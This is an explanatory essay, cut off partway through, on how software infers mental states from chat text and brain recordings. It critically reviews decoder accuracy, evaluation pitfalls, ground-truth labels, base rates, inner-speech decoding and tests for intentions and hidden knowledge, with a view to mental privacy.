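# Machine inference of mental states and the case for protecting mental privacy

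## What does it mean for a machine to infer a mental state?

Mental state inference is the estimation of a thought, intention, emotion or attitude that a person has not stated. Software now attempts this using brain recordings, faces, heartbeats, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Inference from chatbot conversations needs no special equipment. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her edit a sick-leave note to her manager, and mentions that she woke up with a fever again but can still hand over some client work tonight. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from vast amounts of text to read, write and draw conclusions from language. With a suitable prompt, the same model can infer that she may have an ongoing health problem, that she feels pressure to work while ill, and something about her relationship with her manager. The example comes from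 *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study that showed people what a model could infer from their own chat histories.

Such an exchange involves three steps that people often confuse. Storing the woman's message is recording. Noting that she had a fever is extraction, because the software only had to find it in her message. Concluding that she feels pressured to work is inference, because she never wrote that. In the worked example, the software gives this conclusion a confidence of 78%, which is the model's own estimate, not a measured success rate.

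When a model infers a mental state from a message, it uses information from outside the message. It has learned patterns about offices, illness and how people write to a boss, and it applies them to the writer. So it can be right about most people who write such a message and wrong about this one. An electrode records voltage and a camera records light, so inferring fear or intention from either also requires a learned link between the signal and the mental state. That link comes from earlier recordings, often of other people.

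### Targets and traces

Machines try to estimate several kinds of mental state, and what counts as a correct estimate differs between them. The most specific kind is the content of thought, such as the words someone is silently rehearsing or the picture she has in mind. Intentions are what a person plans to do, and hidden knowledge is what a person knows but keeps back, as when a suspect conceals that he recognises a weapon. Emotions can change within minutes, and researchers often place them on two scales, valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). Lasting attitudes, such as political leaning, may hold for decades and show only as a tendency across many small choices.

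A trace is any recorded signal or behaviour used to make such an estimate. Neural traces come from the nervous system. EEG, MEG and fMRI measure electrical activity, magnetic fields and blood oxygenation from outside the skull, and surgeons can also implant electrodes. Bodily traces include the face, heartbeat, breathing, gaze and the sound of the voice. Behavioural traces are records of what people do, such as posts, purchases, likes and chats. The categories overlap a little, since a voice message contains both a bodily trace in its tone and a behavioural trace in its words.

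Researchers can pair targets and traces fairly freely. They can look for emotion, for example, in a brain recording, a face or a post. The trace need not have any obvious connection with the target. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether Americans leaned Republican or Democratic from what they wrote about subjects such as religion, science and music.

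### Training and testing a decoder

A decoder is a model that maps recorded signals to a label, such as a word, an image, an emotion or a political party. Researchers build one from examples whose labels they already know. For instance, a volunteer wearing an EEG cap reads an instruction on a screen to imagine saying "yes", and the software labels the next few seconds of voltages "yes". After many such trials, a training program adjusts the decoder until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. A flexible model can achieve this by memorising its examples, so the match proves little by itself. Researchers therefore keep some of the data out of training and score the decoder only on that.

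A decoder's score also has to be compared with chance. With five equally common phrases, blind guessing gets 20% right, and on a short test luck can push the score higher. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) calculated that a single participant had to reach 23.5% on a five-phrase test before luck became an implausible explanation. The baseline is harder to establish when a decoder writes free text, because its language model can produce plausible sentences without any brain data. One remedy is to feed the decoder noise and see whether the score drops. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), describes an audit in which several systems that turn readers' EEG into text scored about as well on noise as on real recordings.

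A decoder's measured accuracy depends heavily on which data the researchers hold out for testing. EEG signals drift slowly as electrode contact and posture change, so two snippets from the same minute resemble each other whatever the person is thinking. If one snippet is used for training and its neighbour for testing, the decoder can score well by recognising the stretch of recording they came from. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study of decoders that estimate which speaker a listener is attending to, found that splitting individual trials between training and test inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. Holding out whole trials, but letting the same stories recur in both sets, inflated it by at most 2 points. For this reason, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises splitting recordings by session, block or person.

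Each person's recordings also have distinctive patterns. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) warns that if every patient in a clinical study contributes some recordings to the training set, a model can learn to identify the patients and then recall who was ill. Testing on people who are not in the training set prevents this. Such tests are also more relevant to privacy, because a test on the same person only shows what a decoder can do after that person has sat through hours of calibration.

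The two kinds of test can give very different results. On the five phrases, Adeika and Osuagwu got 31.5% right when they trained and tested on the same person, and accuracy exceeded the 23.5% threshold for all 15 participants. When they trained on one person and tested on another, the average was 20.0%, which is chance level. Even the 31.5% may have little to do with thought, because the effect was strongest at frequencies where muscle activity contaminates scalp recordings. Adeika and Osuagwu decline to count it as evidence of imagined speech. The leading entry in the 2020 competition that supplied these recordings had scored 82.6%. The models and the protocol both differed, so the gap has no single cause, but it gives some idea of how much reported accuracy can vary.

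For text, however, Lee and colleagues point out that a simple prompt can replace the labelled examples, because an LLM has already learned social and cultural correlations. It can estimate a writer's mental state without any earlier data on that writer.

### Word error rate and F1

The usual measure for decoders that produce sentences is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the true text. If the true text is "please call my sister tonight" and the decoder outputs "please call sister today", it has dropped "my" and replaced "tonight", which makes two errors in five words, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. Yang and colleagues list one MEG system at 192.5%, partly because it wrote sentences that were too long. The measure also treats all words alike, so dropping "not" from "do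 not call my sister" gives an error rate of only 20% even though it reverses the message.

Accuracy is a misleading measure for decoders that sort people or posts into classes when one class is rare. If 1% of people have a trait, a detector that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the detector finds). Suppose 10 of 20 people have the trait, and the detector flags eight people, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the results. For two balanced classes, random guessing then scores about 0.5, so a reported 0.65 is only about 0.15 better than chance.

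### The ground-truth problem

Both measures compare an output with a label that stands in for the mental state. Researchers call this label the ground truth, which overstates its certainty because they cannot observe the state directly. They take the label from an instruction they gave the person, the person's own report, or an observer's opinion. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) recommends the more modest term "gold standard" for this reason.

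Instructions indicate a volunteer's mental state most reliably when the experimenter supplies the content. If she listens to a story, the transcript is a good record of what she heard. If she is told to imagine a sentence, the experimenter has a record only of the instruction, and she may have mouthed the words or drifted off. Yang and colleagues note that when she chooses her own inner speech, there is no outside transcript.

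Instructions and self-reports can also disagree. *GazeMind* (2026) estimated mental effort from eye movements. Participants' ratings of their own effort correlated at 0.45 with the difficulty the experimenters had set, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *GazeMind* reasonably treats this as evidence that the ratings contain a real signal, but the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variation, so a decoder that matched one perfectly would do badly on the other. Neither is obviously the right measure, since a hard task may take an expert little effort.

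The problem is worst when the labels come from observers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had labelled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Strangers then labelled the same posts. Those who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached an F1 of 0.32 against the writer's labels, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. LLMs from 2023 and 2024 did better than either group, at 0.40. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studied customer-service conversations and found agreement of about 0.21 between customers and outside annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The annotators saw gratitude in some customers who reported relief.

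A model that learns from observers' labels inherits this gap. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained a voice model on observers' ratings and tested it on a new set of monologues. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions of activation scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Language models did better on valence, scoring roughly 0.3, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 when speakers discussed something of great personal significance. An emotion detector with a good published score may therefore be good mainly at predicting how observers would rate a person's emotions.

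Self-report isn't a definitive measure of a mental state either. In one of the datasets that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement between their activation ratings and the observers' was 0.56. In the monologues, where speakers rated themselves right after talking, agreement was slightly below zero. The researchers suspect that timing explains much of the difference, though the first dataset also consisted of acted speech. Someone who watches herself on video is partly an observer. Self-report is also useless for labeling what a person is trying to hide, because she won't report it honestly.

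Labels for attitudes are often proxies for other proxies. Lee and colleagues could use self-declared party on the forum Debate.org. Reddit users declare no party, so the researchers labelled them as Republican or Democratic when their comments won approval in a conservative or a Democratic community. Human readers of the comments agreed with these labels 85% of the time on average. This agreement is stronger evidence that the labels match how these people come across in writing than that they match how they vote.

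### Base rates

Even with perfect labels, a good score is not enough to show how far to trust a single result, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the trait) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who do not). If 10,000 people take it and 1% of them have the trait, it would flag about 90 people who have the trait and 990 who do not, so only about 8% of those flagged would have it.

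| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The test flags 1,080 people, of whom 90, or 8.3%, have the trait. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If half of the 10,000 had the trait, the same test would flag 4,500 people correctly and 500 wrongly, and the share would be 90%.

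People are bad at this calculation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites the standard example of breast cancer screening, where a patient who tests positive has about a 7% chance of having cancer, but even physicians mistake the test's sensitivity for that chance. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major validation studies of tools for predicting violence before trial rarely report the equivalent figure, the positive predictive value, at the thresholds in use.

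The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains the classic statement of the problem. It applies a hypothetical polygraph, more accurate than any in the field, to two groups of 10,000 people. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83 to 98% of those who failed the test would be guilty. Among security employees, ten of them spies, 95 to 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. The percentages vary with the threshold the examiner sets, but the council found that the base rate, the proportion of guilty people in the group, mattered far more than either the threshold or the test's accuracy. A technique can therefore be of some use on a suspect, against whom there is already other evidence, but fail when used to screen a workforce.

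So an employer who dismissed everyone flagged in the table would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The same list is useful to an advertiser, because the trait is more than eight times as common in the flagged group as in the whole population, and a wrong guess wastes only one ad. Suppose an ad costs 5 cents to show and each person with the trait who sees it brings in a dollar on average. Advertising to all 10,000 people would cost $500 and bring in $100. Advertising to only the 1,080 flagged people would cost $54 and bring in $90.

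A large field experiment of the 2010s fits this pattern. According to the review *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, Matz and colleagues matched Facebook ads to predicted personality in a study of over 3.5 million people and found that the matched ads were more persuasive. They did not claim that the method would work on every individual.

But the profit in the example disappears once the list costs more than about 3.3 cents a name. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers and found that the audiences varied greatly in accuracy. For many common audiences, the improvement over untargeted advertising did not cover the price of the data.

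## How much of what a person thinks, hears or sees can brain recordings reveal?

How much a brain recording reveals depends mostly on what the person was doing at the time. A paralysed woman who tries to say a word aloud produces strong activity in the brain areas that control the mouth, and she wants the decoder to succeed. A man listening to an audiobook produces activity that follows the sound. If the experimenters ask him to say a sentence in his head instead, the activity is weaker and they can't tell exactly when he began. If they ask nothing of him, he may not be thinking in words at all.

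Journalists often report a result for one of these tasks as a result for another. For example, TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen* covered an experiment that used brain recordings of volunteers typing on a keyboard.

### Inner speech from implants

Implants pick up the clearest signals. Surgeons place small arrays of electrodes in the cortex to record the firing of nearby neurons. For people who have lost intelligible speech, decoders with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words now turn attempted speech into text almost without error, according to the overview in Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain's *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026).

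*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the same electrodes also pick up speech that a person only imagines. The four participants all had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. They could no longer speak clearly because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles.

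The first test used seven one-syllable words. Participants tried to say each word, said it in their heads, heard it and read it. In three of the four participants, a simple classifier using recordings from one small region identified the word more often than the 14.3% expected by chance in every condition. For one woman, accuracy was 72.6% for inner speech and 97.9% when she tried to speak. For another, it was higher for words she heard (92.1%) than for words she tried to say (80.0%). A given word tended to produce a similar pattern in every condition, and the pattern for inner speech looked like a weaker version of the one for attempted speech.

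Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences that the researchers had chosen, and a decoder wrote them out in real time. It had trained on up to an hour of each person's inner speech, together with older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, where the rates ranged from 26% to 54%, even though both were trying to help.

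Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, then moved a joystick in that order. Many people would remember such a sequence by repeating the words to themselves, and the researchers could infer each arrow's direction from her recordings better than chance. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to copy three line segments, which are easier to picture than to name. The signal grew stronger when they asked her to memorise the arrows in words. In a second participant, the effect was weaker and appeared only once she began to move.

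In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The researchers restricted the decoder to number words, so numbers were expected, but they also tended to rise as the participants counted. The numbers did not rise when the researchers ran the same decoder on imagined sentences.

In both tasks the researchers already had a good idea of what the inner speech would contain. They had less to go on when they asked participants to think about a favourite food or a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were largely gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish these sentences because they couldn't tell how well the output represented what the participants had thought. By their account, nobody had yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free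 thought. They say better recording technology might make this possible, though some people's inner monologue may never take the form of definite words.

### Keeping inner speech out of the output

Because inner and attempted speech are similar, a speech implant could voice something its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, and it decoded inner speech better than chance for all three participants they tested.

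One difference between attempted and imagined speech helps to prevent this. If each electrode's activity is a coordinate, each word is a point in a space with many dimensions. The seven imagined words form roughly the same shape in this space as the seven attempted words, but smaller and shifted to one side. Kunz and colleagues call the direction of that shift, along the line joining the centres of the two shapes, the "motor-intent" dimension.

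Firing rates drift over a session, so the displacement between attempted and imagined speech could have come from the timing of the tasks. The researchers mixed the two kinds of trial at random, and the displacement remained. When they removed the dimension along which they differed from the data, a classifier still recognised the words about as well, but it confused attempted words with imagined ones more often. The dimension was present even in a man who could move only his eyes, so it doesn't depend on visible movement.

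The first safeguard uses this difference. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on attempted sentences labeled with their correct sounds and imagined sentences labeled "silence". It decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced very little output during inner speech. They tested it only on stored recordings.

The second safeguard, for people who want to communicate by inner speech, keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time.

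Both methods guard against accidental output. They offer much less protection against whoever controls the software, because the recordings still contain the inner speech and another decoder could use them. A keyword system also has to process inner speech continuously to find the keyword. Kunz and colleagues describe the safeguards as initial explorations.

### Typing, recorded from outside the skull

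Brain2Qwerty, from the technology company Meta and its academic partners, is the best-known attempt to match implants without surgery. For version 1, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded brain activity from 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder needed the exact time of every keystroke. In the version of the paper published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, version 1 got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

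Version 2 dropped the keystroke times and used far more data per person. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner. They heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text, for a total of 22,000 sentences. *Text Without Typing* describes three stages of decoding:

1. An encoder, a neural network that takes in the continuous MEG signal, produces a draft string of characters along with a numerical representation of each one.
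2. An aligner groups these representations into words, using the spaces in the draft. Its training moves each result closer to the representation of the correct word in an LLM called Qwen3.
3. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained further on this task uses both the draft and the word representations to write a corrected sentence.

The encoder alone had a word error rate of 55%. With the LLM, the average fell to 39%, and the best typist's rate was 22%. A simpler language model of the kind used in version 1, which corrects letter sequences locally, reached 43% on the same data. Most of the improvement over the encoder alone therefore did not require an LLM.

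The LLM also made one measure worse. The full system got 31% of characters wrong, compared with 28% for the encoder and 26% for the simpler language model. When the brain signal is weak, the LLM tends to write a fluent sentence anyway. The Decoder gives an example from the worst-performing participant, who typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and got "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader has no way to tell that this sentence is wrong, whereas misspelled words would at least look unreliable.

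Meta's own texts leave it unclear whether version 2 runs in real time. Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), calls it "capable of real-time sentence decoding". The abstract of the paper, Zhang, Levy and colleagues' *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), applies "real-time" to the MEG recordings and does not claim live decoding. The Decoder's account of the paper lists real-time operation as still missing. It seems that version 2 removed one obstacle to live use, the need for keystroke times, but has not yet run live.

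Brain recordings made during typing also reveal less about thought than the headlines suggest. The useful signal came mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, and the volunteers were typing sentences that the experimenters had supplied. A camera over the keyboard would have captured the same content. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that recordings can reveal sentences a person considers but does not type.

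It also leaves open whether the method would work for its intended users, who cannot type, as The Next Web (2026) points out. Implants have worked for such users. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis typed by attempting finger movements, after calibration on as few as 30 sentences. They reached up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

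### The gist of a story

Older work used fMRI to decode what people heard. For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned three participants while each listened to 16 hours of stories. d'Ascoli and colleagues explain in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025) that fMRI measures blood oxygenation, which changes slowly, so each image reflects several seconds of speech and words cannot be read off one at a time.

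Tang and colleagues worked around this by guessing and checking. A language model proposed ways to continue the sentence, a second model predicted the brain activity each proposal would cause in that participant, and the decoder kept the proposals whose predicted activity best matched the scan. The results captured the gist but not the wording. When a speaker in a story said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder's version was that she had not started learning to drive. The decoder's word error rate was 92 to 94%, but that measure counts paraphrases as errors.

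This figure is probably the source of the 8% word accuracy that Meta's announcement gives for "other non-invasive methods", compared with 61% for Brain2Qwerty. If so, Meta compared decoding a known sentence as a person typed it with paraphrasing a story a person heard.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether participants could resist decoding. When participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story while a story played, decoding got much worse. Decoders trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance. So at the time, building a decoder required many hours of a person's cooperation, and using it required their continued cooperation. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought there was "very likely a long way to go" before anyone need worry about scanners detecting thoughts.

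Two years later, Tang and Huth weakened the first of these protections. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), they trained decoders on long recordings from a few people, then learned how a new person's brain activity corresponded to theirs. This replaced most of the new person's training with about an hour of scanning, which they could spend watching silent films. The decoded text was less accurate than with a decoder built from many hours of the person's own scans, but it still related to the story being told. The person still had to lie in the scanner and pay attention, and could still try to resist decoding by silently naming animals.

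### Ranking heard words

MEG is fast enough to follow individual words, so researchers have used it for the narrower task of training a decoder to rank a list of candidate words, given a recording and the moment a word began. D'Ascoli and colleagues pooled recordings from 723 people who were listening or reading. Yang and colleagues report that the correct word was among the decoder's top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones extended this kind of word classification in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* and obtained what they described as the first non-invasively decoded text to beat chance on standard measures.

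Two of them later found a serious flaw in the way such decoders receive their data. The decoder gets three seconds of recording for each word, starting when the word begins, and processes all the words of a sentence together. Most words last only a fraction of a second, so the recordings overlap. If the next word begins 0.2 seconds later, its recording contains almost the same signal, shifted by 0.2 seconds. By matching the two, a neural network can work out how long the first word lasted. Since "the" is usually short and "remarkable" is not, knowing the length narrows the options without any information from brain activity.

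Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, measured the effect on 50 common words, using the recordings of one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech:

| What the decoder received | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with no brain data, all words together | 22.0% |
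| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, each word separately | 5.8% |

The brain data made almost no difference with all the words together. Real recordings have a clear advantage only in the last two rows, which separate the words, and that advantage is under four percentage points.

In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other decoders. A decoder given random noise ranked the right word in the top ten of 50 candidates 63.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for one given brain recordings. They also found that the length of the input could reveal a sentence's duration or number of words. After they removed these cues, brain recordings beat noise by a modest margin in one of three datasets and by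 very little in the other two. For whole sentences, brain recordings had no consistent advantage.

Their results affect how to read newer scores. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) tested their system on 50 words and found the correct one among its top ten guesses 64.1% of the time, where chance is 20%. RUNE's main classifier ranked the correct word first only about 12% of the time. The system still processes up to 50 overlapping windows together, so word durations may account for much of the 64.1%.

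Once Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the shortcut and decoded each word separately, an LLM could combine the guesses into sentences far more effectively, and the word error rate fell to 36.6%. To reach that rate, they used a 92-word vocabulary, supplied the number of words and the start time of each, and averaged five recordings of the listener hearing each word. With a single recording, the error rate was 65.6%. An eavesdropper would have none of this help. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to detect the start of each word from brain activity alone, their detectors identified about 61% of word onsets and produced many false alarms.

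### EEG-to-text and the language model

EEG headsets are cheap and portable, so a working EEG-to-text decoder would matter more for privacy than one that needs a hospital scanner. Several systems were reported to turn readers' EEG into sentences, but they scored as well on noise as on real recordings (see the first section). Yang and colleagues list other faults that make decoders appear to work when they don't.

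Some researchers supplied the correct beginning of the sentence during the test, so the language model only had to guess the next word each time and its mistakes never accumulated. Others tested decoders on new readers but used the same sentences as in training, so a decoder could score well by reproducing sentences it had already seen. Under such conditions, one system, UniCoRN, scored 58.1 on a measure of how many output words also occur in the true sentence, but it scored only 18.5 on new sentences. Shuffling the brain data hardly changed the scores of systems with this fault, so those scores must have come almost entirely from the language model.

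Descriptions of the output can be generous too. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) describes its MEG decoder as capturing "the core semantics" of sentences. In one of its examples, from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes remarks that it is a little cold for the time of year, and the decoder produced "here is a few doubt when the end of the station said remarked".

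The most careful EEG study had more modest results. Marquardt and colleagues recorded one of their own contributors for about 49 hours while that person silently read fiction, one word at a time, in constantly changing fonts. Their decoder ranked the word on the screen among its top ten candidates more often than chance, even for fairly rare words, and it improved steadily with more data. When they removed the electrodes over the back of the head, its advantage over chance shrank by about a third, which suggests that part of the signal came from seeing the word. This is good evidence that EEG contains some information about what a person is reading, but the decoder is still far from producing a transcript.

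Inner speech is even harder to decode. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Csaky and colleagues, who recorded one person with both EEG and MEG and used only five words. Decoding accuracy was 30 to 40% when the person read the words silently, compared with 20% by chance. For inner speech, accuracy stayed essentially at chance with every decoding method they tried.

*Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It reports better-than-chance decoding of imagined words in people whose recordings were not used in training. The method converts the imagined-speech signal into the signal that hearing the same words would produce. However, studies of this kind depend on very constrained material. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), the 13 participants in the analysis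 had heard or imagined only two poems, each 27 seconds long.

Free thought has no transcript, which creates a problem that Marquardt and colleagues describe as circular. Researchers need a moment-by-moment transcript to train the decoder, but they need the decoder to get the transcript. Asking people afterwards doesn't solve this, because even a truthful report that someone thought "I like bananas" doesn't give the time of the thought to within a tenth of a second. Better hardware alone won't solve the problem. A decoder trained on reading or listening might solve it, if the decoder transferred to inner speech.

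### Pictures seen and remembered

Reconstructed images look more impressive than decoded text. Most come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs over 30 to 40 hours in a powerful fMRI scanner. A decoder translates the brain activity into the numerical features that an image generator uses, and the generator turns them into a picture. In *Brain-IT* (2025), Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues reported that one hour of scans from a new person gave results comparable to those earlier methods achieved with 40 hours.

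An image generator can invent plausible detail just as a language model can invent a sentence. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2025), Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues found that the test photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset closely resembled the training photographs. Methods that worked well there failed on a dataset where the test images differed more from the training images. The researchers concluded that such methods may largely recognise a familiar category, with the generator filling in the rest. A method could produce a convincing picture of a giraffe after detecting only "animal on grassland", and a viewer couldn't tell which details came from the brain recording.

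Decoders built for images a person sees don't automatically work on images the person remembers or imagines. *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods on both and found that performance on seen images was a poor predictor of performance on imagined ones. Simpler decoders often transferred better than complex ones.

The strongest result for memory produced text instead of pictures. For *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa scanned six people while they watched short video clips and later while they recalled them. His method started from meaningless text and replaced words until the text's meaning matched the features decoded from the scan. The descriptions of watched clips were good enough to pick out the right clip from 100 about half the time. For recalled clips, the best participants reached nearly 40%, against a chance rate of 1%. Participants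 were deliberately recalling clips from a known set, on cue. Even so, the recall result is better evidence of access to mental content than any of the typing or listening results, because nothing on the screen showed the clip being recalled.

### Equipment, data and cooperation

| Result | Equipment | Data from the person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech, Kunz and colleagues | Electrodes in the brain | Up to an hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempted speech | Silently repeated set sentences |
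| Attempted typing | Electrodes in the brain | As few as 30 sentences | Tried to move the fingers |
| Brain2Qwerty 2 | MEG | 10 hours | Typed on a keyboard |
| Heard words, Jayalath and Parker Jones | MEG | About 80 hours | Listened |
| Silent reading, Marquardt and colleagues | EEG | About 49 hours | Read one word at a time |
| Gist of stories, Tang and colleagues | fMRI | 16 hours, later about one | Listened attentively |
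| Seen images, *Brain-IT* | fMRI | 1 to 40 hours | Looked at photographs |

The equipment is still an obstacle to covert use. An fMRI scanner fills a room, and MEG needs a room shielded from the Earth's magnetic field and a head that stays still. Smaller MEG sensors that work at room temperature could ease these requirements, and The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty 2 kept most of its accuracy with half its sensors. EEG is the only method in the table that someone could plausibly wear at work, and its results for decoding words are the weakest. But researchers have also tried to use EEG to tell whether a suspect recognises a weapon and whether a listener is upset, which requires much less information than writing out a sentence.

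The amount of data each person must supply is also falling, because decoders can learn from other people's recordings. In one comparison, the median word error rate fell from 66.5% when Brain2Qwerty 2 was trained on a single typist to 47.8% when it was trained on all nine. The encoder's character error rate fell from about 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

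Brain recordings are harder to decode without the person's cooperation. A volunteer in a scanner can disrupt decoding by moving her head or thinking about something else, and she can go home. Someone with an implant can't remove the electrodes when she wants privacy, and she may be unable to speak without them, so she has to rely much more on how the software handles her inner speech.

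## Can brain recordings reveal intentions, hidden knowledge or lies?

Testing for a particular intention or piece of knowledge is easier than decoding sentences, because the examiner supplies the possible answers and can repeat the question many times.

### Predicting a choice

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight volunteers in an fMRI scanner to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds later. Four possible answers followed in random positions, and the answer a volunteer chose showed whether she had added or subtracted. She couldn't know beforehand which button she would need, so activity during the delay couldn't reflect preparation for a finger movement. The researchers searched many brain regions and got their best result from a small one near the midline at the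 front of the brain, where a decoder identified the hidden choice 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A year later, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making it. Their 14 volunteers watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. Activity in one frontal region predicted the button better than chance seven seconds before the decision. Allowing for the delay in fMRI signals, the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds. Accuracy was only about 60%, against 50% by chance, according to *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum*. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using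 UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner.

The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* interprets the result to mean that an unconscious process has already "decided" while the person still thinks the choice is open. That seems too strong a conclusion from 60% accuracy. The same figure would result if people had a slight early leaning towards one hand and often went against it.

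Neither experiment comes close to reading a plan. A choice between two equally likely options contains one bit of information. If its errors are evenly spread between the two options, a decoder that is right 71% of the time supplies about 0.13 bits per choice, and one that is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03. Identifying one plan from a list of a thousand would take about ten bits. Open-ended plans have no such list, and a decoder can only output labels it was trained on. If a volunteer had secretly decided to multiply the numbers or leave the experiment, the decoder would still have output "add" or "subtract".

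The button presses also had no consequences for the people making them. Haynes himself said that choosing a house or a job is hard to study in a scanner (quoted in *The “free will” experiment*, a 2010 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True).

Implants give a clearer signal, at least for movements. *NI-ACT* (2026) used recordings from electrodes in the movement areas of monkeys' brains. Before the cue to move, a decoder correctly identified the direction of a monkey's upcoming reach, out of eight, in 64.0% of trials (chance was 12.5%). After the cue, it was correct in 89.5%. In another test, activity from the half-second before the cue was enough to direct a complete grasp. This is useful for someone who wants to control a robotic arm, but the monkey already knew its target, and the researchers knew the eight possible directions in advance.

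### The concealed information test

Testing for hidden knowledge has a longer history. Most versions use the P300, a rise in voltage over the scalp that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, describe the usual procedure, the concealed information test:

1. The examiner chooses a detail that only the culprit and the police should know, such as the stolen object. This is the probe.
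2. The examiner adds several similar items that have nothing to do with the crime, and a target that the person must watch for and answer with a different button.
3. The items appear one at a time in random order. The test usually needs several hundred presentations, because background noise hides the response to any single one.
4. Software averages the responses to each kind of item. The target should produce a large P300 in everyone, which confirms that the recording works.
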